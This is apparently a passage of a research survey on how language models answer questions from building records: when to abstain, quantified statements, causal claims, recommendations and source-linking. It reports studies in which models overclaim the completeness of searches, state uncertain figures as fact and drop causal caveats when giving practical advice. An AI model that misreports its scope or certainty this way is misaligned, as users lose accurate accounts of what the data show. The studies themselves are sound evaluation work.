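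GPT-5.5 looks cautious here, with no wrong answers, although it answered most of TrustDABench's unanswerable questions. The kind of gap probably explains the difference. Gruenbaum and colleagues' two unanswerable questions are about things that no system holds, such as a customer-satisfaction score, so a search finds nothing. In TrustDABench, the data often still contain a plausible substitute, such as a second column or a related field. D-104 is closer to the TrustDABench cases because its Brandschutz value is a ready substitute for the blank.

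Two measures describe the trade-off:

coverage = answerable questions answered ÷ all answerable questions

accuracy when answering = correct answers ÷ answerable questions answered

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) measured both for QueryProof, a system that uses fixed rules instead of the language model to decide when to abstain. The rules compare the question with a semantic layer and the database. The system abstains if, for example, the question concerns a period that the data don't cover, and asks for clarification if a term matches two approved definitions. Lee also tried letting the small language model choose between definitions. This avoided a few needless requests for clarification but produced four times as many unjustified answers to ambiguous questions.

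One version of QueryProof abstained or passed the question to a larger language model when its confidence fell below a threshold. The test had 40 answerable questions.

| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the threshold | 28 | 26 | 2 | 70% | 92.9% |
| With the threshold | 24 | 24 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The version with the threshold avoided two wrong answers and lost two correct ones. Its 16 failures to answer consisted of 12 needless abstentions and 4 needless requests for clarification. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the harm that each kind of error does. If a wrong answer is c times as costly as withholding a correct one, the system should answer only when its probability of being right, p, satisfies:

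p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer and a needless question to the user are equally harmful, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. If a wrong fire rating is 19 times as harmful as a needless question, the threshold is 95 per cent. This probability is difficult to estimate, and Lee's fitted confidence model ranked answers less well than the simple hand-written rule it replaced.

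QueryProof was perfectly accurate on answerable questions but not safe on the rest. The version with the threshold answered 9 of the 16 questions that could not be answered from the data, and 4 of the 16 that needed clarification. The evidence is limited because Lee designed the databases, rules and questions alone, and found before the final run that some rules contained phrases copied from the test. Lee removed them but warns that the test was no longer fully independent.

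Letting the language model decide whether to answer has produced mixed results. In *M3* (2025), a small open-weight language model correctly abstained on 73 of 100 unanswerable questions about a clinical database. In 12 of the other cases, it ran a valid query but presented the results as something else, and in 15 it answered from general knowledge. On ifc-bench's questions about incomplete information, Hellin and colleagues' best system got 58 to 62 per cent right, though they also count estimates with stated assumptions as correct.

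*LatentRefusal* (2026) trains a small classifier to recognise unanswerable database questions from a language model's internal activations, which requires direct access to those activations. The language model itself can also be trained to abstain, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that this skill transfers poorly to new subjects and that fine-tuning can even weaken it.

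Much of the harm from abstention comes from treating it as all or nothing. A system that refused the whole corridor question because of D-103 would also withhold the clear results for D-101 and D-102, whereas abstaining door by door would keep them. The refusal should also give a specific reason. In *PassiveQA* (2026), a program works out why the system can't answer, and the language model only puts that reason into words. For D-103, the program could report that it searched every property set and the door's type and found no fire rating, so the user would know to look outside the building model.

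## Turning records into sentences without overstating them

A language model can have the right records and identify the gaps in them but still misstate what they show. Each faulty sentence below starts from values that are in the records. The room areas come from the site that Alder and Birch share, and the door types come from the JSON version of the corridor records. The trend uses new invented counts of doors without a fire rating in the building model, 40 in March and 32 in April.

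| Error | Faulty sentence | What the records support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | "Room 202 is 6 m² larger than room 201." | 9 m² larger by net area, or 10 m² by gross area |
| "All" for "some" | "All the corridor doors have a rating of 60." | D-101 does, D-104 may, and D-102 doesn't |
| Trend from two values | "The number of unrated doors is falling steadily." | It was 8 lower in April than in March |
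| Cause from a difference | "D-103 and D-104 have no FireRating because they are type T-3." | Both are type T-3, and both have a blank FireRating |
| Lost uncertainty | "D-104 has a 60-minute fire rating." | A vendor's property named Brandschutz holds 60, which may be the fire rating |

The first sentence subtracts room 201's gross area of 30 m² from room 202's net area of 36 m². Both figures are in the records, but gross and net area measure different things.

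### "All", "some", "no" and "most" as relations between sets

Linguists call words such as "all" and "most" quantifiers. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions, which treat each quantifier as a relation between two sets. R contains the things the sentence is about, and S contains the things with the stated property. In "most doors are rated 60 minutes", R is the doors and S is everything with a 60-minute rating. R ∩ S is their overlap, and n(R) is the number of things in R.

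| Word | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| All | R ⊆ S | Everything in R is also in S |
| Some | R ∩ S ≠ ∅ | At least one thing is in both |
| No | R ∩ S = ∅ | Nothing is in both |
| Most | n(R ∩ S) > n(R) ÷ 2 | More than half of R is in S |

Exactly half does not count as "most". An "all" statement is true whenever the set of records R is empty, so if a query for basement doors mistakenly finds none, "all basement doors have a rating of 60" passes the test.

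### Which doors "most" counts

Suppose the vendor confirms that Brandschutz = 60 is D-104's fire rating, but D-103's rating is still unknown. Then whether most doors are rated 60 minutes depends on which doors are in R.

| Doors counted | Stored rating of 60 | Share | "Most doors are rated 60 minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | D-101, D-104 | 2 of 4 | False |
| Those with a known rating | D-101, D-104 | 2 of 3 | True |
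| Those that a search for FireRating finds | D-101 | 1 of 2 | False |

The first row is about stored ratings, so D-103's blank counts against the claim. Whether most of the doors themselves have a 60-minute rating is undecided, because D-103 could bring the total to three. If k of n doors have the property and the records leave another u open, the true share lies in this range:

k ÷ n ≤ true share ≤ (k + u) ÷ n

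Here the share is between 2/4 and 3/4, so "most" may or may not be true. It would be certainly true if the lower figure were above one half, and certainly false if the upper figure were one half or less. Some summaries don't depend on the blank rating for D-103. "Some doors have a rating of 60" is true because of D-101, and "all doors have a rating of 60" is false because of D-102.

Stating the denominator fixes the claim: "Of the four corridor doors, two have a rating of 60 minutes, one has 30, and one has no rating on record." A shorter version, "two of the three doors with a known rating have 60 minutes", is also correct and shows that the count may leave doors out.

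A language model can state how many records matched a search only if it receives that number. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the search returned the message "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, results with either this kind of wording or a version that began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". With the original wording, 62 per cent of answers overclaimed, for instance by giving 20 as the archive's total, while none did with the new wording. The new wording also warned that the list was not exhaustive and could include instructions on how to treat it, so the total alone might have had a smaller effect.

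For the corridor search, "2 of 4 doors have a FireRating" would be a better heading for the results than "2 doors found". The answer should give the user both numbers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tests how language models review sets of files, counts an incomplete review as misleading even if it merely fails to mention its scope.

### How often language models get quantified statements right

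Eida and colleagues measured this with a task called STAT-TO-TEXT:

1. GPT-5.5 generated 100 synthetic tables on subjects such as healthcare and farming, each with 15 rows and between five and ten columns.
2. Four open-weight language models each wrote 20 statements about every table, using quantifiers such as "all", "most" and "no".
3. The language model that wrote the statements also wrote a Python program to test them. It received the column names but not the values, so it had to write a general test.
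4. The program ran on the full table and marked each statement true or false.

The researchers then marked the statements for 30 of the tables by hand.

| Language model | Tables completed | Accurate, according to the code | Accurate, according to people (sample) | Code and people agree (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
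| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B referred only to columns and values that were in the tables, but fewer than half of its statements were accurate when checked by code. Eida and colleagues write that both GPT-OSS models reached at least 90 per cent, which is true of the human marking, but the smaller model scored 87.3 per cent in the code check.

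Some of the apparent errors came from the code that checked the statements. Its verdicts differed from those of the human markers on 211 statements, and in 172 of these the code rejected a statement that the markers considered true. One program rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8, so it was testing for "all" rather than "most". The accuracy figures from the code are therefore probably too low, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the least reliable tests.

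GPT-OSS 120B, a stronger model, wrote 20 statements about one table of 15 patients. Two were false, both because they overstated the data with too strong a quantifier. One said "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL", but this was true of only three out of six. The other said that all patients aged 70 or older had cholesterol above 230, but only two of the three did.

Several of the true statements were hardly more useful. "All patients with diastolic blood pressure of 70 are diagnosed with arthritis" describes one patient. Two more of the 20 statements generalise from a single patient, although the prompt told the language model to avoid conditions that fit only one or two people. Adding the count would make the problem obvious, since nobody would mistake "the one patient with a diastolic pressure of 70 has arthritis" for a pattern.

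A project database is harder to summarise than these tables. Fifteen rows fit easily in the context, and each statement needs only one table. The language models also chose what to write about, so they could pick easy patterns, whereas a user's question fixes the subject. The accuracy figures leave out tables for which a model failed to produce usable statements or code (22 of the 100 for GPT-OSS 20B). Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes on tables this small, but that wouldn't show how well they handle hundreds of doors with records spread over several tables.

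The patient table also has no blanks, so it doesn't expose a weakness in how the tests handle them. The code Eida and colleagues print turns anything that isn't a number into a missing value, which fails both "at least 60" and "below 60", as a blank does in SQL. If a table held only door D-101, rated 60, and door D-103, with a blank rating, such a test would reject "all doors have a rating of at least 60" but accept "no door has a rating below 60".

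### Classifying sentences by what follows from the records

Marking a sentence false doesn't show how it differs from the data. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) proposes classifying sentences by whether the sentence follows from the data and whether the data follow from the sentence.

| Relation to the data | Example |
|---|---|
| Well matched | "D-101 has a rating of 60 and D-102 has 30." |
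| Too weak | "D-101 has a rating of 60." |
| Too strong | "D-101 has a rating of 60, D-102 has 30, and both close by themselves." |
| Independent | "D-101 closes by itself." |
| Contradictory | "D-102 has a rating of 60." |

The seven categories include separate ones for sentences that are true or false regardless of the data. Being "too weak" is not always a fault, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

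The categories do not measure how serious an error is. With D-103 unknown, "most of the four doors have a 60-minute rating" neither follows from the records nor contradicts them, so it counts as independent. As van Deemter acknowledges, an unrelated sentence about a cat on a mat would be in the same category. The analysis must also account for what readers will infer. van Deemter discusses half-truths, such as boasting of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that it is almost bankrupt. "Most doors with a known rating have 60 minutes" could mislead in the same way if readers take it to apply to the whole corridor.

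In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to apply the seven categories to texts from two domains. They conclude that the classification is workable, but results varied considerably between the domains, and people and language models judged the texts differently. Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), reports that the people reached only low to modest accuracy, while the language models showed some promise. Someone reviewing answers on a building project may do better with a narrower question, such as which doors a sentence counts.

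### Trends and causes

If a building model had 40 unrated doors in March and 32 in April, those two counts are no evidence of a steady fall, because a straight line fits any two values. Extending that line would predict that every door will have a rating by August. The total may also have changed. If the model had 200 doors in March and 160 in April, then 20 per cent were unrated in both months, and the number could have fallen because someone deleted doors. "The number of unrated doors went from 40 of 200 in March to 32 of 160 in April" includes the totals and doesn't suggest progress.

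Causal claims need more than a pattern in the records. D-103 and D-104 share a type and both lack a FireRating, but the same person may have modelled both doors, or both may have come from one vendor's library. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey, notes that systems and tests in this field still deal mainly with descriptions of data. It recommends stating the assumptions behind causal claims, checking them against the data where possible, and leaving the rest for the user to judge.

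The available measurements come from outside construction. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three small language models explained unusual days in students' records of sleep, activity and mood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each of the 14,922 explanations for 16 kinds of overreach, such as treating a correlation as a cause or drawing a broad conclusion from a few days. The small models often described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause that the data did not support, such as stress or social withdrawal. Supplying more data, such as phone use and location, did not reliably help. Instructions to keep to the evidence and separate observation from inference reduced the overreach but did not eliminate it. The marking is somewhat subjective, as two of the researchers judged 100 explanations and agreed on 75 of them about whether there was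 any overreach.

Shared wording may make such errors more likely. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that language models were more likely to treat one statement as the explanation of another when the two used similar words. For example, a model might treat "D-102 has a low fire rating" as the explanation for "D-102 failed its fire inspection", although the door may have failed because of a broken closer.

Stronger language models can recognise weak causal evidence, but they point it out much less often when the user asks for practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios about companies' use of AI, each containing a correlation that was not enough to establish a cause. An answer counted as cautious if it acknowledged this, named a specific problem such as a missing control group, and proposed a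 further check. Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 per cent of answers were cautious when the prompt was academic, but only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent when it asked for practical advice. When practical prompts requested a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 answer in 200 was cautious.

Asking the language model in a follow-up to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored caution in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases. The models could evidently produce the caveats, so a system can routinely prompt for them. The definition of caution is so demanding, though, that a short answer with a brief caveat would fail it. The experiment also can't show whether the follow-up would make models reject causes that the data support, because no scenario contained good causal evidence.

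### Carrying uncertainty through a calculation

Labelling a value as uncertain does not stop language models from overstating figures calculated from it. Another tool in the archive that Jeffries studied estimated the page on which a search term appeared. When the tool's output gave the estimate as a plain page number, every answer overstated its certainty. Labelling it as an estimate reduced the share of answers that did so to 20 per cent. Some of the remaining errors involved a second page number, which the tool had calculated from the same estimate and the models presented as definite.

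The count of rated doors has the same weakness until someone confirms what Brandschutz means. If an answer describes D-104's rating as an assumption and then reports "two of the three doors with a known rating have 60 minutes", it presents the total as fact even though the total depends on that assumption. It should give the count as two of three if Brandschutz is the fire rating, and one of two if it isn't.

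## From facts to a recommendation

An answer can describe every door correctly, state its uncertainty and still recommend the wrong action. The records are enough for a description, but a recommendation also requires a rule, a list of the user's options and a reason for preferring one of them. A building model seldom contains all three.

### The parts of a recommendation

Suppose the user with the four corridor doors now asks, "What should we do about this corridor?" The user originally asked which doors to replace, so they had already decided to replace some. The new question leaves the action open, and the answer "Replace D-102" then depends on five parts.

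| Part | For D-102 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record | FireRating = 30 | The building model |
| Rule | Corridor doors need 60 minutes | The user |
| Inference | D-102 falls short | Comparing 30 with 60 |
| Available options | Replace the door, or upgrade it | Suppliers and fire-test evidence |
| Choice | The cheapest option that meets the rule | Prices and the user's priorities |

The building model and the user's rule are enough to show that door D-102 falls short, but not to recommend replacing it. That also depends on prices and on whether the manufacturer has a tested way to bring this type of door up to 60 minutes. If it does, and a new door costs €1,500 and an upgrade €700 (invented prices), upgrading is cheaper. If it doesn't, the user has to replace the door.

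The rating of D-103 is blank, yet the advice to check it on site needs very little further information. Let r be the price of a new door, i the cost of a site check and p the probability that the door already has a 60-minute rating. The average costs are:

replace at once: r

check first, then replace if necessary: i + (1 − p) × r

Checking first is cheaper when i < p × r. With a €50 check and a €1,500 door, that holds whenever p is above 3.3 per cent. This assumes the check settles the question and a short delay does no harm.

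A supported answer could therefore read:

> D-102 falls short because its stored rating is 30 minutes and you need 60. You could replace it or, if the manufacturer has a tested method, upgrade it. The building model has no prices for either. I recommend having someone check D-103 on site before you spend money on it, and asking the vendor whether Brandschutz = 60 is D-104's fire rating.

The user can start both checks immediately and decide about D-102 once the prices arrive.

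### Retrofit advice compared with a simulation

Shu and Zhao (2025) ran an early test of this kind of advice in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* They asked seven language models to choose energy improvements for 400 US homes. The prompt described each home by 28 properties, such as floor area and thermostat settings, and listed 16 packages of heat pumps, insulation and appliances with their costs. Each model had to name the package that would cut carbon dioxide emissions most and the one that would pay for itself soonest. The prompt did not state how much energy each package would save, so the models had to infer it.

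The standard was EnergyPlus, which simulates a building's energy use from its physics. For scoring, the researchers merged the 16 packages into ten options and ranked them for each home. A language model's pick counted as a top-5 match if it was among the simulation's five best. The row for random picking is this report's addition for comparison and assumes that all ten options are equally likely.

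| | Top-1 match | Top-3 match | Top-5 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Emissions, average language model | 38.8% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| Emissions, best result | 54.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 92.8% (ChatGPT o3) |
| Payback, average language model | 11.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Payback, best result | 14.3% (DeepSeek R1) | 44.0% (Gemini 2.0) | 52.5% (Gemini 2.0) |

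The 92.8 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, since half of the options count as a match. On payback, the average language model did worse than random picking by the top-3 and top-5 measures. The likely reason is a consistent mistake about this formula:

payback time = cost ÷ yearly saving on energy bills

Most of the language models chose the package with the lowest purchase price, regardless of the savings. But a €2,000 package that saves €100 a year takes 20 years to pay for itself, while a €6,000 package that saves €600 a year takes 10. When Shu and Zhao added a reminder to consider both cost and savings, the models discussed both but often recommended the same package as before.

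For both aims, the language models also agreed with one another less often than chance would predict. Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 showed detailed working. Both assumed a figure for the home's current energy use, reduced it by an assumed percentage for each improvement and compared the results. Differences in these assumptions led to different recommendations. The prompt contained none of the assumed figures, so a user could not have checked the savings against the records.

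### What agreement with a simulation shows

A match shows that the language model made the same choice as a physics-based calculation for that home. It doesn't show that the household would save as much as the calculation predicts. As Shu and Zhao point out, simulations often assume that occupants follow fixed schedules, whereas real people may turn the heating up after an upgrade.

A miss isn't always bad advice either. If the best package saves 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the second best saves 1.9, choosing the second costs the household very little. A ranking treats this the same as a choice that saves half as much. A more useful score would measure the share of the benefit lost:

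loss = (benefit of best option − benefit of chosen option) ÷ benefit of best option

In this example the loss is 5 per cent.

In a newer study, *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, the same group trained a small language model on the simulation's results (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They simulated nine measures, such as wall insulation and solar panels, in 538,416 homes and held back 2,000 for testing. The language model received up to 21 properties that a homeowner would usually know and returned three measures for each aim. The simulation's best measure was among the three for 98.9 per cent of homes when the aim was to cut emissions, and for 93.3 per cent when the aim was quick payback. Before this training, the figures were 79.3 and 49.8 per cent.

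These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the language model now had three chances to name the best of nine measures. Lighting and solar panels filled 67 per cent of the places in the simulated top threes for payback, so a fixed list containing both might also score well. The researchers scored only responses that a program could parse, and the trained version produced fewer of these than the original.

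The training and test answers come from the same kind of simulation, so the result shows that a language model can learn to imitate the simulation, including any errors in it. The system also shows homeowners predicted savings, costs and payback times, which come from patterns learned in training rather than from records in the context. The evaluation scored only the choice of measures, not these predictions. If a project already has the simulation and its inputs, it would be safer for software to run the simulation and for the language model to explain the results.

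Some advice cannot be checked against a simulation. Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst includes. Published estimates for bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) therefore used expert judgement as the standard. Seventeen practitioners completed 168 reviews of answers from eleven language models, without knowing which model wrote each one. They found inaccurate or misleading information in 37 per cent of the answers.

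The language models had no retrieval, so this figure describes ungrounded answers and gives a baseline for grounded ones. An answer counted toward it if it had even one error. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so the study can't show how often experts would agree. Grounding also wouldn't settle every dispute. For example, whether replacing or upgrading D-102 is better for the climate may depend on whether the analysis includes disposal of the old door, and someone has to state that rule.

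### Language models placed above a specialist tool

A project with a good calculation tool may still use a language model to combine the tool's result with other records and write the advice. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether the combined system is as accurate as the tool alone. The main test used 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each normal or with one of five faults. The tool was a statistical classifier trained on other runs of the same plant.

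Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run from a numerical summary. Kim repeated the same request to see how often an answer changed on its own, then asked again with the tool's diagnosis added. The next version also told the models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either, and the one after that also included the language model's own earlier diagnosis.

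| | Accuracy | Tool's corrections missed (of 295) | Right answers lost (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% | | |
| With the tool's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| With the instruction as well | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| With their earlier diagnosis as well | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |
| Tool alone | 83.3% | | |

The tool's diagnosis improved the language models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, but they were still 5.9 points less accurate than the tool. Choosing the right source in every disagreement would have given 92.8 per cent accuracy. The language models mostly failed by rejecting correct diagnoses. In 295 cases the tool was right and the language model's initial answer was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them.

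Accepting bad advice was less common. The language model had been right and the tool wrong in 99 cases, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 15 of them. In 14 of those 15, it copied a false alarm about a plant that was running normally.

Individual language models responded to the tool's advice in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections, but kept only 3 of its 12 right answers when the tool was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers when the tool was wrong, but accepted none of 15 corrections. It was as accurate as the tool both with and without advice, so it gained nothing from advice that could have corrected 15 of its 25 errors. The instruction to weigh both sources did not fix the problem, because it made the language models more resistant to good advice as well as bad.

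Kim's prompt may have contributed, since it stated that the tool's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence. The main test also used a low reasoning setting. With a higher one, four of the language models diagnosed more accurately on their own, but they did not clearly get better at combining the two sources.

Kim also gave language models deliberately wrong advice about vibrating bearings and semiconductor equipment, and some abandoned correct diagnoses in every dataset. On one set of bearing data, adding the vibration frequencies at which each fault would appear reduced these reversals by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements without adding information did not help.

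These experiments test diagnoses rather than repair advice, so they apply to the inference in a recommendation but not to the choice between options. For that inference, it makes sense to report a validated tool's result unchanged and have the language model flag any disagreement for a person to settle. A team that wants the language model to overrule the tool should first show that the combined system outperforms the tool alone on the team's own cases.

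### Judging advice without a known right answer

Often no simulation, expert or tool can provide the right answer in time. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging advice in these cases by how widely it holds when the question or situation changes. They call this property epistemic warrant and estimate it with four tiers of tests. The examples below apply the tests to "Should we replace D-102 or upgrade it?"

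| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the advice reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording | Swap the two options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | The situation becomes narrower | The corridor has to stay open during the work | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts | Ask about all the doors on the floor | Basic Warrant |

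The category depends on the lowest tier in which the advice reverses, and advice that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. This method is useful because a reversal can show the user what to find out next. For example, if the advice changes when the corridor has to stay open, the user should find out whether it must stay open before ordering anything.

A confidence score gives no such guidance and can mislead. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100 per cent confidence in their answers to a question about concert ticket sales. Both reversed their answers when Vardi and Sedoc repeated the question and when they reworded it.

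The researchers tried the method on 100 everyday choices, such as whether a motorcycle or a train is safer. For six of seven language models, people agreed more on questions where the advice received a higher category. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. For a separate set of 40 questions, experts had set or reviewed the expected categories in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice received the expected category 60 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30 per cent, while guessing would average 25 per cent.

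Agreement among people is only indirect evidence, since many people can share a mistake. Vardi and Sedoc also acknowledge that a "stubborn" language model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. The retrofit study suggests how this could happen. A model that always picks the option with the lowest purchase price will give stable advice about payback, but that advice will often be wrong.

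The result also depends on which variations someone tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned Strong Warrant for its answer on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. By definition, an answer with Strong Warrant should hold in every reasonable narrower case. But Spanish would be the wrong choice for someone moving to Moscow, and Russian for someone moving to Madrid. Haiku generated the eight narrower versions itself, and either it left out such cases or it answered them badly.

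Even a varied sample can miss a problem. If the advice should reverse in 20 per cent of reasonable cases, the chance that eight randomly chosen cases include none of them is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The test questions were general and came without project records, which raises another difficulty for advice about a particular door. If D-102's stored rating were 60 instead of 30, the language model should no longer recommend replacing it. Vardi and Sedoc treat a reversal in a related situation as a limit on the advice, not a fault, but a user could still take "Strong" to mean "better". For D-102, advice that never changes may mean that the language model is not using the record. Changing the rating in a copy of the building model would show whether this is happening.

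The method is best used to find open questions before a decision. Vardi and Sedoc describe it as one input to the decision, because the stakes and how hard the decision is to reverse also matter.

### Whether users check the advice

Showing the records behind a recommendation protects a user only if the user looks at them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. 947 said they check its answers some of the time, 14 said they always do and 39 said they never do.

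People may check less than they report. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems that cite references. The students were asked to judge the accuracy of the answers, but their click and hover rates on references stayed below 25 per cent for every system. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is very small, and mouse movements don't record references that someone reads without clicking or hovering.

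Sources seem to help more than explanations do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. A fluent explanation of why D-102 needs replacing could therefore persuade the user without making the advice any easier to check.

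The source can be short. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a user study of data extraction, found that people judged answers about as well from retrieved passages as from the full text. It also found preliminary evidence that people more often rely on answers inappropriately when the answers are complex, as recommendations usually are.

General warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people find errors. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and sources slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't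 show whether the labels led anyone to check the answer.

A link to the record also supports only part of a recommendation. A user who opens D-102's record will see the 30 and may assume that the whole recommendation is sound, although the record contains nothing about upgrades or prices. The answer itself should therefore say what is missing, for example "Replace D-102, unless an upgrade is possible; no upgrade price is available." This is more specific than a notice that AI can make mistakes, and the user can see it without clicking anything.

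### Responsibility for the advice

A disclaimer may not protect the organisation giving the advice. Blanchard and colleagues recount *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. By similar reasoning, a firm whose assistant tells a client that D-103 complies could struggle to defend itself by pointing to the blank in the building model. But the case concerned a customer-service chatbot, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat technical advice.

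Professionals also have their own duties. Courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that the courts treated these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors. The duties of surveyors and engineers depend instead on their own professional rules, contracts and local law. Before anyone orders a replacement for D-102, a qualified person should still confirm the stored rating, the 60-minute rule and whether an upgrade would be enough.

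## Linking each value and claim to its source

Linking each value to its source lets a reader confirm a stored rating quickly, without searching the building model for it, and lets software check the answer against the record. To make the link, the language model can write a reference that a program replaces with the value, write the value itself with an identifier that a program checks, or name the table cells that support a statement.

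### Letting a program insert the value

The first method, SymGen, comes from *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023). It works like this:

1. The records go into the context as JSON.
2. The language model writes its answer with field names in double curly brackets where the values should go.
3. A program replaces each field name with the stored value. It keeps the link, so a user who hovers over the value can see which field it came from.

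In simplified notation, the second step might produce:

```
D-102 has a fire rating of {{ D-102.FireRating }} minutes.
```

The user sees "D-102 has a fire rating of 30 minutes". The language model can't miscopy the 30 because it writes a reference instead of the number. A reference to D-103's FireRating can't produce a number because that field is blank. The brackets can also hold a calculation, such as one room's net area minus another's, so the program does the arithmetic. However, the language model can still type "30" as ordinary text instead of using a reference.

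Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games, and more than 99 per cent pointed to the right field. A program that instead searched the data afterwards for matching values was right only 35 to 46 per cent of the time, because the same number often appears in several fields. A building model in which 30 and 60 appear in many fields would cause the same problem.

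Writing references can make a model's answers worse. Without worked examples, GPT-4 answered 94 per cent of 32 finance questions acceptably in plain text and 88 per cent with references. GPT-3.5's share fell from 94 to 66 per cent. These models are old, and the drop is probably smaller now.

The researchers also tested whether the links help people find mistakes. They recruited 60 people online to check four game summaries each, two with links and two without, against the statistics. Each summary had a 50 per cent chance of containing a wrong number. With links, people took about 2 minutes on average instead of 2.5 and felt slightly more confident, but they found the errors equally often either way.

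The researchers created each of these errors by replacing a reference with another that had a similar value, so hovering over the wrong number would usually have shown that it came from the wrong field. In a practice example, the summary gave a player 38 points instead of 37, and the 38 linked to the team's three-point shooting percentage.

### Checking a number before displaying it

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal from the World Bank, the language model writes the number and attaches the identifier of a claim. A claim is a stored fact with seven parts:

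⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata⟩

With an invented date and revision, the claim for D-102 would be:

⟨c2, FireRating, D-102, 3 March 2026, 30, minutes, revision C⟩

The software that fetches the records returns them as claims. The language model then puts each number it uses inside a tag:

```
D-102 has a fire rating of <claim id="c2">30</claim> minutes.
```

When the application displays the answer, a program looks up c2 and compares the two values. If they match, the number gets a mark and a link to its source; otherwise, it gets a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark at all.

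Each of four matching rules can be allowed or disallowed for a given project. In the table, v is the number in the answer, converted to the claim's unit, and v* is the stored value.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | v = v* | "30" for a stored 30 |
| Rounding | v and v* are equal after rounding to d decimal places | "0.9" for a stored 0.86, with d = 1 |
| Alias | v × s = v*, where s is a permitted scale | "1.2 thousand" for a stored 1,200 |
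| Tolerance | v is within a set margin of v*, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 27" for a stored 27.4, with a margin of 2 per cent |

The right matching rule depends on the property. Exact matching suits fire ratings, but it can reject harmless rounding. In Solatorio's example, the database held 5.69201612823412 per cent for the Philippines' economic growth, the language model wrote 5.69, and the exact rule produced a warning.

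The rounding rule has the opposite weakness because it rounds both numbers. When rounding to one decimal place, a displayed door width of 0.94 metres matches a stored width of 0.86, since both round to 0.9. It would be safer to round only the stored value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

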